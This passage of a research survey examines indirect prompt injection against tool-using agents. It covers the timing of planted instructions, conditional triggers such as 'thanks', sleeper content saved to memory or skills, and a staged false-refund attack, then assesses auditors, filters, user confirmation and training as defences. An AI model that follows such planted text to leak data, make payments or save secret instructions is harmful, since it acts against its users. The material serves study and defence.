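An agent can read a planted instruction at one step and do the harm at a later one. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured this delay using *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without written reasoning. When the model obeyed the planted text, it acted in the same step in only 29% of banking runs, compared with 66% of messaging runs. In *MemHarmBench* (2026), agents saved a planted rule to memory and followed it in a later session, after the original text had gone.

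Jia and colleagues also asked how far the outcome is settled once the agent has read the text. They replayed each run exactly up to that step, then let the agent continue from there four or eight times. If p(s) is the probability that the agent obeys after reading the text in situation s, and p̄ is the average of p(s), the share of the variation already fixed at that point is:

V = variance of p(s) / [p̄ (1 − p̄)]

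V is 1 if the agent always obeys in half the situations and never in the others, and 0 if it obeys half the time in every situation. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without written reasoning and 0.62 with it. An agent that reasons before acting therefore makes part of the decision after reading. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B obeyed in 32% of runs instead of 42%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed in 80% instead of 62%.

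With reasoning switched on, two runs from the same situation agreed in only 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. Researchers who run each case only once can therefore easily mistake chance variation for an effect of timing.

### Three comparisons of early and late text

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated simulated workplaces such as hospital billing and railway booking systems. Their benchmark has 87 tasks, averaging 15.6 steps each. They looked for fields that an outsider could write to and that the agent had read during a run without an attack. They then planted text in the earliest such field, the second earliest or a random one, keeping the attack style the same.

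Earlier text consistently succeeded more often. Mou and colleagues give the rates only in a plot and state only the direction of the effect, so its size is hard to judge. Across the whole benchmark, the same style of attack succeeded 59% of the time against GPT-5, 76% against GPT-4.1 and 33% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those figures already reflect a preference for early fields. The random setting is also a weak stand-in for late text, because it sometimes selects the earliest field.

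In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) found mixed results for agents that read screenshots and operate a computer. Early planted messages were visible in the first screenshot, for instance as the first email in the inbox, while late ones appeared only in a later screenshot, for instance as the last email. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late messages, and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, to early ones. These rates too appear only in a chart. The two agents' overall success rates are consistent with 26 email cases and 13 messaging cases, each run three times. If the timing test used the same cases, the sample was small enough that the reversal between the two models could be noise.

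*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports the steepest decline with depth. In ReAct, a common design, the agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Rashidi wrote 20 office tasks, each with a planned sequence of three tools, and planted an instruction in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call. GPT-4o-mini attempted every task once at each depth. The last column of the table is calculated from Rashidi's counts.

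| Tool result with the planted text | Obeyed | Read but not obeyed | Never reached | Success rate | Success among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0 of 1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the planted instruction at any depth. When the instruction was in the first tool result, the model made no tool call in nine of the 20 runs, so it could not have read the instruction. In the other 11, it ignored the instruction.

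### Unread text, remaining steps and position

Most of the decline Rashidi reports comes from planted text that the agent never read. When asked about the week's meetings, GPT-4o-mini checked the calendar and answered without opening the contact list, so text planted there could not affect the answer. The attack succeeded in 57% of the runs that reached the second tool. If the agent had reached that tool as often as the first, the overall success rate would have been about 51% instead of 20%. The planned tasks did not extend to the fourth and fifth positions, so the zero success rates there are little evidence about longer tasks.

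Among runs in which the agent reached the planted text, success still fell from 67% at the first tool to 29% at the third, but the 29% comes from only seven runs. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Rashidi also used the number of tools the agent called to infer whether it had read the text, which is unreliable if the agent calls tools out of order. In one of the two successes at the third position, the agent had called the third tool first.

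Mou and colleagues reduced this problem by using only fields that the agent had read in an attack-free run. A second difference remains, because text that the agent reads early stays in its context longer and has more chances to take effect. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of obeying at each step after it reads the text. It will obey 51% of the time if 14 steps remain, and 19% of the time if four remain. The adversary therefore gains from planting the text early, even though the agent is equally likely to obey at each step.

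Rashidi varied the maximum number of turns between three and seven and found almost no change in success. The agent usually finished within three steps, so this result does not rule out an effect from the number of steps remaining.

When an agent meets planted text earlier or later, the text's position in the context also changes. In *AgentDojo*, planted text was most effective at the end of a tool's output, and Mou and colleagues found that it was most effective in the last field of a result. Jia and colleagues isolated the effect of position by moving the tool descriptions from the start of the context to just after the newest observation. The tasks stayed the same, but the planted text now ended about a quarter of the way through the context instead of near its end. The rate at which Qwen3-8B obeyed the planted text fell from 48% to 29% in banking and from 68% to 54% in messaging.

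An observation is normally near the end of the context when the agent first reads it, whether that happens early or late in the run. Newer observations then push it further from the end. Text planted early is therefore in a weaker position if the agent doesn't act on it at once, but it has more remaining steps in which to take effect. The balance between these two effects may differ between models, which could explain why the two Claude models gave opposite results.

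### When place passes for time

Early and late text usually also come from different sources. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, tested how much the source matters by planting identical text in 36 places across coding, office workflow and other tool-use tasks. They counted only runs in which the agent retrieved the text, so unread instructions did not affect the results.

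An agent running on GPT-5.4 obeyed text in a project's documentation 2.6 times as often as the same text in a code or data file. The documentation consisted of a README file, which introduces the project, and a TODO file, which lists remaining work. When the text asked for a secret inventory of the project's files, the agent complied in 86% of runs if it was in the README, 61% in the TODO file, 30% in a data file and 19% in a code file. Guo and colleagues use the term *trust region effect* for agents behaving as if some parts of their surroundings deserved more trust than others. A plausible reason is that people do put instructions in documentation but seldom in data files.

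In these tasks, the effect of where an instruction is planted can easily be mistaken for the effect of when the agent reads it. The coding tasks told the agent to look over the project, including any documentation, before starting work. An experimenter who recorded only the step at which the agent read each text would probably find that early text worked better, even if the type of file explained the whole difference. The same doubt applies to Rashidi's tasks, where the first tool was often a file or email search and the third a tool for writing notes or searching the web.

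Conversely, reading order can produce what looks like an effect of place. To check for this, Guo and colleagues took one workflow task with four sources (Slack, GitHub, Confluence and Jira) and wrote instructions for all 24 possible reading orders, so each source came first, second, third and fourth equally often. They combined these orders with four locations, five harmful requests and three positions within each source, for 1,440 runs on GPT-5.4.

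| Order in which the agent read the source | Success rate | Source of the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8% | Slack | 6.9% |
| Second | 3.5% | GitHub | 5.8% |
| Third | 5.4% | Confluence | 4.1% |
| Fourth | 4.9% | Jira | 1.4% |

This is the cleanest of the timing tests, and it shows no steady decline in success as the agent reads the planted text later. Attacks succeeded slightly more often when the agent read the text first, but the 95% intervals for the four positions overlap, and text read first also had the most remaining steps in which to affect the agent. Early text may still have a modest advantage, since the test used one task and one model and attacks rarely succeeded at any position. A drop as steep as Rashidi's, from 60% to 10%, looks unlikely when the agent reads every source.

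The best place to plant text also varies between agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its coding runs, so it would usually miss text planted there, although the text often worked when the agent did open the files. On a simulated professional network in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), nearly all the successful attacks on Llama 4 Maverick were planted in the "About" section of a profile.

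Longer tasks were harder to attack, which suggests that extra steps don't always help the adversary. GPT-5.4 followed the planted text in 23.8% of runs with a single coding job, 12.2% with two or three jobs and 10.7% with four or five. The jobs differed between groups, so their content may explain some of the difference.

Some of the recent models that Guo and colleagues tested followed planted instructions so rarely that timing could hardly matter. The attacks used a fixed wording, and their success rate never exceeded 2.6% against GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, although Grok 4.6, which is newer than either Claude model, still complied in 14.4% of coding runs. But testing with a fixed wording understates the danger. Text written by a model trained to attack the much older GPT-4o worked in 33% of 30 tests on GPT-5.4, while three standard wordings failed every time. None of the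 timing comparisons used text optimised in this way, and Rashidi's positive results all come from GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model.

### Easy to sway and much at stake

An agent may be easiest to sway when little is at stake in its own task. In one of Rashidi's successful attacks, the user had only asked about the week's meetings. The agent was one lookup away from finishing, and a mistake in its answer would have done little harm. But text in the calendar result led it to email the schedule to the adversary, which was not part of the user's task. Sending that email was a *consequential action*, one that affects the outside world, leaves a lasting change or delivers a result.

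In Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away, but an agent that can send email or move money could do serious damage at almost any step. By the measure used for games, its value spread is therefore high throughout the run. The likelihood that planted text will lead it to the harmful action varies much more over the run. An adversary who wants an additional action, such as a leaked file, can therefore target the moment when the agent is most compliant.

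An adversary who wants to corrupt an action the user did request has less freedom over timing. For example, changing the recipient of a payment does harm only when the agent pays, so the agent must read the planted instructions before then and still be influenced by them when it pays.

An agent's current task may matter more than how far it has got. Cao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an inbox containing a planted message that requested a harmful task. The model attempted that task in 97% of runs when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in 17% when the user had asked only for a summary. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between replying and the planted request. If so, an agent that is already sending messages is both well placed to do harm and easier to persuade, because sending another message seems less out of place. The comparison covers one model on one platform.

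*ASPI* (2026) also defines the moment of attack by what the agent is doing. It presents the same harmful goal either during ordinary work or in the answer to a clarifying question from the agent. Agents were more vulnerable when they had asked for clarification, which can happen early or late in a task. The answer contains information the agent needs, so the planted instruction arrives as part of the task.

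Early steps can still matter because they affect later ones. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested this with honest information, by removing details from a request and supplying them partway through the run. On one benchmark, agents that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through scored 0.78, against 0.40 for agents that never learned it. Supplying missing constraints made little difference, no matter when they arrived. There were only 5 to 28 tasks for each kind of information, and honest clarification is only a rough parallel to an attack.

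Rashidi suggests checking the first tool result for planted text, since 67% of the successful attacks used text planted there. That share depends heavily on tasks that the agent could often finish after one lookup. In the four tasks that involved stealing a file's contents, attacks succeeded twice with text in the first tool result and three times with text in the second, because the agent usually had to find a file before it could open it. An adversary who knew that the agent checked only the first result would plant the text in the file.

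## Tool-using language agents: planted instructions that wait for a later action

An agent that carries on normally after reading a planted text may still be manipulated by it later. The text may contain an instruction to act once the user says a certain word, or a false record that does no harm until the agent relies on it.

### Commands and conditions

In a *trigger-based injection*, the planted text tells the agent to take a harmful action only if some condition is met. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) generated 896 pairs of planted texts to compare these injections with direct commands in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. Both texts in a pair had the same harmful goal and appeared in the same document, but one told the agent to act at once and the other told it to wait for something the user would say. The tasks and tools came from *AgentDojo*.

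Every test had two turns. In the first, the user made an ordinary request, such as for a summary of recent emails, and the agent read the document. In the second, the user sent a harmless message containing the trigger. An attack succeeded if the agent made the tool call that served the harmful goal and the simulated tool carried it out. The last two columns of the table split the results for conditions by the turn in which the agent acted, though some agents acted in both.

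| Model | Direct command | Condition | Condition, first turn | Condition, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 0.3% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

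Conditional instructions might succeed more often than direct commands only because the second turn gives the agent another chance to obey. To rule this out, Szczepaniak and colleagues gave the direct commands the same two turns with the same second message, and no model carried out a direct command in the second turn. They also counted the successful conditional attacks in which the agent did nothing harmful until the second turn. These made up about 99% of the successes on Grok-4.20, all of them on the larger Llama model and 87% on Gemini, but only 45% on the smaller Llama model, which often ignored the condition and acted as soon as it read the text.

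These counts show that most of the agents waited for the next message. Because the user always supplied the trigger, it is unclear whether the agents were waiting for it specifically or would also have acted if the user had said something else.

Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that conditional instructions are most dangerous for the models that best resist direct commands, but their results only partly support this. Five of the seven models obeyed at most 0.1% of direct commands, but the share of conditional instructions they carried out ranged from 2.1% to 34.2%. A model's resistance to direct commands is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to conditional instructions. All the models except Grok-4.20 also date from 2025 or earlier.

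The most effective triggers were phrases that end a conversation, such as "thanks" or "bye". Grok-4.20 carried out 59.6% of the instructions tied to these phrases, compared with 19.3% of those tied to a request for some task. Szczepaniak and colleagues point out that users pay little attention when a conversation is ending, which could help an attack go unnoticed. This cannot explain why the models obeyed, however, because the experiment had no real users. Perhaps an agent that has just been thanked is more likely to follow the planted instruction because it has no other request to handle.

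The researchers also attacked eight coding agents and Google Assistant, testing conditions and commands in 30 trials each per product. Conditions succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials and commands in at most 3%. With so few trials, a measured rate of 43% is compatible with a true rate from 27% to 61%. The commands may also have been unusually weak, since one of Guo and colleagues' planted requests usually worked on GPT-5.4. Szczepaniak and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger command could narrow the gap.

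### Finding the instruction before it takes effect

Training a model to ignore planted commands does not fully protect it from planted conditional instructions. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama with such training, followed none of the commands but 11.8% of the conditional instructions, always in the second turn. Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that by then the model treats the planted text as part of the trusted conversation history instead of as outside data.

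Unlike a change to a single video frame, a waiting instruction must stay in the agent's context until the trigger arrives, so a defender has time to find it. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested three existing filters, each set to flag about 1% of harmless documents. The best, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, caught 53% of the conditional texts. After retraining on examples of conditions, it caught 88% and cut the attack success rate against a Llama agent from 34.3% to 7.5%.

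Their own filter, DeFuse, scores overlapping 15-word windows and flags a document if any window scores too high. DeFuse cut the success rate to 3.0%, but with a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. At a much stricter threshold, with 0.1% false alarms, 25.8% of attacks still succeeded. Long documents are a particular problem. If the filter wrongly flags a harmless window with probability p, and errors in different windows are independent, it wrongly flags a document of N windows with probability:

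1 − (1 − p)^N

If each window has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless document of 2,000 words, or about 400 windows, has a 98% chance of triggering at least one. The threshold therefore has to depend on document length. DeFuse also relies on the wording of the condition, and Szczepaniak and colleagues did not test it against an adversary who rewords the text to avoid detection.

### Sleeper attacks in memory and skills

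In a *sleeper attack*, planted content stays with the agent after it finishes one request and takes effect during a later one. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models on 1,896 purpose-built cases with simulated tools. The harms included unauthorised payments, account takeovers and leaks of private data.

The planted content could remain in the session context (the conversation so far), the agent's memory (its saved notes), or its skills (reusable written guides to particular kinds of task). A tool returned the planted text during the first request. For memory and skills, the text included an instruction to save something without telling the user. A second, harmless request then gave the agent an occasion to act on the planted content. Code checked whether the agent had made the required tool calls in the right order and with the right details, such as the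 adversary's address.

Li and colleagues tested three kinds of planted text. Some texts contained a complete harmful instruction to carry out later, some left out details that the agent had to get from the user, and some contained only a false fact to store, such as a wrong saved address. The table gives success rates averaged from the results for each model. In the direct attack, the agent read the text and did the harm during the same request.

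| Planted content | Direct attack | Session context | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction with missing details | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

The averages hide large differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 93% of the complete instructions saved in skills but only 9% of those left in the session context. GPT-5.4 carried out none from the session context and about 35% from memory or skills.

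The delay may not explain all of the difference between direct and sleeper attacks. Li and colleagues refined the wording of the sleeper attacks on a separate model but adapted the direct attack from an older benchmark. Their agent also had standing instructions to review its memory at the start of each request and to read the relevant skill before using a tool, so it was very likely to encounter the planted content again. An agent that searched its memory less often would presumably be harder to attack.

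When the false facts had to go into memory or skills, the agent saved them in 68.0% of runs. It later used them in 73.2% of those runs, so about half of all attempts succeeded.

Li and colleagues tested whether the danger outlasted a session by taking cases in which the agent had saved the content but not yet done harm, and making another request in a new session. Of the complete instructions that Qwen3.5-Plus had saved in memory, 41.0% had already succeeded and another 44.6% succeeded in the new session. For skills, the new session added at most about 4 percentage points. Some of the increase may come from the second try alone, since an agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

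False facts in the session context became less effective over time. On Qwen3.5-Plus, their success rate fell from 62.7% at the shortest delay to 40.7% by the twentieth interaction. The rate fell less for false facts in memory, from 49.3% to 42.7%, and for those in skills, from 68.5% to 63.1%.

Li and colleagues also tried two simple defences on this model, a list of cautionary rules and a filter on tool results. Both lowered most of the attack success rates, but complete instructions saved in memory succeeded slightly more often with either defence than without one.

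### Tool calls and deadlines as triggers

Li and colleagues then compared triggers for complete instructions. They tested only the session context, not memory or skills, and used two Qwen models with 50 cases for each kind of trigger.

| Trigger | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| A particular tool call | 12% | 12% |
| Mention of a deadline | 88% | 82% |
| Emotional remark | 86% | 76% |
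| Two cues combined | 78% | 72% |
| Place name or keyword | 72% | 64% |

A tool call is the most precisely timed of these triggers because it links the harm to one action in the agent's work, but it was also the least reliable. The time cues were deadlines mentioned in the user's later request, such as a cutoff that afternoon, rather than a time or date at which the agent should act.

Li and colleagues do not explain the gap. The agent may easily notice a cue in the user's message because it reads that message just before deciding what to do, whereas with a tool-call trigger it has to remember the condition in the middle of its own work. This would fit the finding that "thanks" worked better than a request for a task.

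But the cues themselves may matter less than the table suggests. Li and colleagues kept the planted instruction the same and changed only the wording of the user's later request. All four kinds of added wording raised the success rate by at least 52 percentage points. An irrelevant remark might have had a similar effect, but the comparison does not include one. It also omits how often the agent acted without the cue, which matters to an adversary who wants the instruction to stay dormant until the chosen moment. The results are therefore weak evidence that precision makes a trigger unreliable.

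### A refund three steps later

Planted text can also cause delayed harm without a trigger. *Blocking at the Boundary* describes *staged injection*, in which the adversary tailors the text to how the task is expected to unfold. The text influences at least two causally linked steps, and the agent still produces the kind of result the user requested.

In one example, an agent checks a shop's refunds against its orders, payments and returns. Without an attack, it issues two approved refunds and notes that the shop has already refunded another order. The attacked run goes differently:

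1. The agent issues the first approved refund. The tool's response includes a false record, according to which the payment processor returned the earlier refund on the other order and the money never arrived.
2. The agent compares the order, amount and payee in this record with the shop's genuine records, and they match.
3. It accepts the claim and issues a third refund, of $3,612.59.
4. It lists this refund in its report as a correction.

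The third refund comes three material steps (steps that advance the attack) after the false record enters the run. Checking the details did not protect the agent, because the details were real and only the claim that the earlier refund had failed was false.

The researchers collected 479 successful attacks of this kind on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and used them to test ways of checking an action before it takes effect. In 87% of these attacks, the path to harm had three or more material steps. The agent finished the original task intact in 81% of them.

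These attacks show that the method can work, but not how often it does. A language model designed each attack from a complete record of the agent doing the same task without an attack. The model had up to three attempts, and after a failure it could use a diagnosis of what went wrong to design the next one. The researchers kept only successful attacks, and at most one for each original run.

Before this selection, 505 of 837 planned attacks had worked on Claude Code and 765 of 1,016 on Codex. These are not success rates either, because the number of attempts varied and the scheduler skipped combinations of goal and hiding place that had already worked on the same run. The adversary could also prepare unusually well because it could study the exact task it would attack, while a real adversary might have to practise on a similar one.

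### Fixing the plan in advance

Planted instructions and the preference rule used against Atari agents are both fixed in advance. The adversary's own program applies the preference rule, using new information at every step, whereas an adversary who plants text usually has to rely on the agent to retain it, recognise the right moment and obey.

Any of these steps can fail, and the adversary cannot adjust the plan during the run. An adversary whose perturbation fails in Pong can try again when the ball returns, but a failed staged injection can only help the adversary design a later attack. Planting several copies of the instruction would give the adversary more chances to succeed, but would also give a filter more chances to detect one.

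The adversary also cannot tell how much is at stake when the trigger occurs. A user who says "thanks" is probably about to leave, but the agent may have no valuable data within reach. The trigger may also never occur. In the experiments on trigger-based injections, the user always supplied it, so success rates were measured only in cases where the trigger occurred. If an attack works 60% of the time after a user says "thanks", but only half of users say it, the overall success rate is 30%.

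An adversary can partly make up for this by studying earlier runs to learn which records the agent is likely to consult and which decision they will affect. The approach works best for tasks that follow much the same course each time.

"Timed" describes trigger-based injections fairly well, because the adversary chooses the condition that triggers the harm, though not the exact step. It fits staged injections more loosely, because the adversary plans a sequence of events but the agent's progress through the task determines when the harm occurs. A false fact in memory is better described as delayed, because it takes effect whenever the agent uses it, which may be at a consequential moment that the adversary did not choose.

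None of these experiments tests whether the same interference does more damage at some moments than at others, which is the main advantage of timing an attack in games. Szczepaniak and colleagues found that a model that refuses a direct command can still follow it when a condition is attached. They measured how often each trigger led to the harmful action, but not whether waiting for the trigger made the harm greater or harder for a user to notice.

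## Checking a language agent's action before it takes effect

Planted text can sit in an agent's context or memory for many steps, but the harm usually happens in a few messages or tool calls. A defender can therefore apply critical-state hardening to language agents by checking each consequential action just before it takes effect. Unlike WocaR and CARRL, which change how an agent learns to act at critical moments, this check leaves the agent unchanged and adds a second program that can stop the agent from acting. *Blocking at the Boundary* presents such a program, called an *auditor*, and a benchmark for comparing it with others.

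### What the auditor checks

The auditor reviews only consequential actions, meaning messages and tool calls that could affect the outside world, leave a lasting change or deliver a result. Actions are classified by what they could do rather than by the tool's name, so issuing a refund counts but looking up an order doesn't. This measure is cruder than value spread, since it treats a small edit to a notes file the same as a large payment. But it doesn't require an estimate of future reward, which language agents don't normally produce.

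For each action, the auditor receives the agent's starting instructions, the user's request, the agent's tools and permissions, and every earlier message, tool call and tool result. It also receives the full pending action, including, for example, an email's recipient and text. It does not receive the agent's private reasoning, the result of the action or any hint that an attack is under way. It then allows or blocks the action.

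### 3,112 decisions from 479 pairs of runs

The researchers took the 479 successful attacks they had collected on Claude Code and Codex and paired each with a clean run of the same task. A language model picked out the consequential actions in every run, and code confirmed that each one appeared word for word in the record. This produced 3,112 decisions, 1,501 from clean runs and 1,611 from attacked ones.

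An auditor should block an action only if its effect depends on the planted text and achieves or materially advances the adversary's goal. This applies to 1,140 actions. The other 1,972 should pass, including 471 from attacked runs, because an agent under attack still does much of its ordinary work. An auditor therefore cannot score well just by recognising that a run was attacked. A language model with access to the full runs and the adversary's plan proposed the labels. The researchers reviewed all of them, but no independent annotators did.

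### Tracing an action to its sources

An office agent has to copy amounts from invoices and addresses from emails, so an auditor cannot block every action that depends on text an adversary might have written. On the benchmark, that rule would have blocked 84% to 100% of legitimate actions. The researchers' own auditor, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), instead works out what role each text played:

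1. Code lists every text in the run and marks those an adversary could have influenced, which means everything except the system prompt and the user's request. A language model notes what the user asked for and which files the user told the agent to rely on.
2. The model splits the pending action into elements, such as the recipient, the amount and each factual claim. For each element, it looks for the text that supplied the value and the text that led the agent to choose it.
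3. Code checks that the passages the model quotes really occur in the run.
4. The model judges whether the user's request justifies each use of a text, whether that use materially changes the action, and whether other evidence contradicts it.
5. Code blocks the action if a text that an adversary could have influenced had an unjustified, material effect on any one element. The text must also have steered the agent without the authority to do so, or conflict with other evidence.

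In the refund attack, for example, PAA blocks the third refund because the shop's payment record contradicts the claim that the earlier refund had failed.

### How many harmful actions it blocks

With Claude Sonnet 5 as the underlying model, PAA blocked 86% of harmful actions and 6% to 8% of legitimate ones. The best of the earlier auditors, ARGUS, blocked 44% to 47% of harmful actions and 16% to 33% of legitimate ones. ARGUS allows an action only if the user's task or a trusted source supports it and the action stays within limits derived from the task.

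Part of PAA's lead comes from the scoring. ARGUS gives no verdict on final messages, so the researchers counted them all as passed. Final messages made up 460 of the 1,140 harmful actions, so the table also gives results for tool calls alone. Each cell shows the share of harmful actions blocked, then the share of legitimate actions blocked.

| Agent | Auditor's model | PAA, all actions | ARGUS, all actions | PAA, tool calls | ARGUS, tool calls |
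|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% / 6.0% | 44.1% / 32.5% | 86.9% / 7.0% | 75.4% / 48.1% |
| Codex | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.0% / 7.7% | 47.3% / 15.8% | 87.5% / 7.1% | 77.8% / 20.0% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.5 | 88.9% / 21.9% | 52.6% / 43.3% | 91.4% / 18.5% | 89.9% / 64.0% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 67.9% / 14.0% | 55.0% / 30.6% | 77.3% / 14.5% | 90.4% / 38.7% |

On tool calls, ARGUS also stops most attacks, and in one case more than PAA, but it blocks far more legitimate actions. Switching PAA's underlying model from Sonnet 5 to GPT-5.5 more than tripled its false blocks on Claude Code and cut the share of harmful actions it blocked on Codex from 86% to 68%.

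Some of the false blocks are debatable. In one group of Codex tasks, the user forbade the agent to create files, but the agent's skill required it to write one. These actions are labelled legitimate because no adversary caused them, but PAA often blocked them for breaking the user's rule. Without this group, PAA's false-block rate on Codex falls to 5.6% with Sonnet 5 and 7.6% with GPT-5.5.

### The cost of false blocks

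Even a low false-block rate adds up over a long task. If the auditor wrongly blocks 7% of legitimate actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a task with ten consequential actions is:

1 − (1 − 0.07)^10 ≈ 0.52

About half of these tasks would therefore stop at least once. At the 22% rate that PAA had with GPT-5.5 on Claude Code, 92% of them would.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because an auditor that misreads the user's request may block several related actions in the same run. If errors cluster in this way, they affect fewer tasks than independent errors would. Clean Codex runs averaged 3.7 consequential actions, so independent errors at the 7.7% rate would have affected about 25% of runs. PAA with Sonnet 5 blocked an action partway through 5% to 7% of eligible runs and a final result in 14%, which adds up to at most 21%.

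The researchers replayed recorded runs instead of stopping live agents, so they did not test what happens after a block, which determines how much a false block matters. In 88% to 89% of the attacked runs, the first action that PAA blocked with Sonnet 5 was harmful, but a live agent might then have tried another way to cause the same harm. The checks also use a lot of computation, typically 64,000 to 71,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per decision, or roughly 700,000 for a ten-action task.

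### Asking a person

A system can ask the user to confirm a suspicious action instead of blocking it. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the company sorted a browser agent's actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. The agent had to ask before making financial transactions, sending emails or deleting calendar events.

OpenAI trained a later agent to ask the user before completing any action that affects the outside world. In tests reported in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it asked in 91.0% of relevant cases. The rate was 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100% for financial transactions and changes to permissions. But the agent decides when to ask, so planted text that manipulates it could also stop it from asking.

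Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file, which led to what *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". In August 2026, the company made an automated check, auto mode, the default on its individual and team plans. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

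Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. A study of 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Each tester received one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An adversary could exploit this by delaying a harmful action until the user has approved many harmless ones.

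The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic, which sells the product, also doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked in the study, so the 89% is not directly comparable with PAA's 86%.

An auditor could make confirmation more useful by reducing the number of requests. If users had to approve only the actions the auditor flagged, a 7% false-block rate would lead to an average of 0.7 unnecessary requests in a clean ten-action task, compared with ten if they had to approve every action.

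### What a last-moment check misses

Checking actions one at a time works badly when harm builds up gradually. Suppose an auditor blocks only payments above $500, and planted text leads an agent to make ten payments of $400. Each payment passes, but together they come to $4,000. PAA receives the history of the run and could in principle detect the pattern, but it must still judge that a particular payment makes a material difference.

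In code reviews, PAA blocked only 33% to 78% of harmful actions, depending on the agent and the underlying model. In 58% of the misses, it misjudged whether the planted text had a material effect. In another 35%, it did not fully trace the effect to its source, typically because it failed to connect a final message with a compromised report from earlier in the run.

False data can also pass the check if nothing contradicts it. A planted bank account number for a new supplier would probably pass, because the agent has no earlier record to compare it with. The auditor itself reads the adversary's text and could be misled by it. The paper does not test attacks designed to mislead the auditor.

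### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Other defences operate throughout the run. One is training the model to resist planted instructions, which is the closest equivalent to the uniform robustness training used for game and control agents.

Mou and colleagues used ToolHazard to generate 1,040 training examples in 60 simulated workplaces, none of which appear in their benchmark. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, first to imitate successful runs without attacks and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with planted text. The reward for a run τ was:

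R(τ) = R_task(τ) − R_injected(τ)

R_task measures success at the user's task, and R_injected measures success at the adversary's. An agent that does nothing fails the user's task, so it cannot earn the full reward by refusing to act. The table gives the results before and after training.

| Model | Benchmark | User's task completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | ToolHazard | 38.2% → 70.7% | 25.1% → 22.8% |
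| Qwen3-4B | AgentDojo | 30.0% → 41.7% | 14.2% → 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ToolHazard | 67.6% → 75.9% | 36.1% → 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | AgentDojo | 43.1% → 52.1% | 29.2% → 18.3% |

Both models became more useful and harder to attack, but many attacks still succeeded. Training on planted text explains only part of the improvement. A version of the 8B model trained with imitation and reinforcement learning, apparently without attack examples, already had an attack success rate of 19.3% on ToolHazard's benchmark. Its rate on AgentDojo was 27.1%, so the attack examples mattered much more there.

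Mou and colleagues did not train larger models, but some recent larger models are far more resistant to attacks. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July 2026. Without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded in an average of 0.09% of attempts against the newest Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't separate the effect of training against attacks from the effect of general ability. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks on an older Claude model, so attacks tailored to the newer models might work better.

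### Screening everything the agent reads

A filter can check each document before the agent uses it. In the experiments on conditional instructions, the best filter stopped most attacks but wrongly flagged some harmless documents. When auto mode's filter suspects an attack, it adds a warning to the agent's context, which makes false alarms less disruptive.

A filter checks a text before anyone knows which action it will affect. It may also miss a staged injection, which can be a plausible false record with no suspicious command. An auditor that reviews a pending action, such as a refund, can check how the agent is about to use that record.

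### Keeping outside text away from the planner

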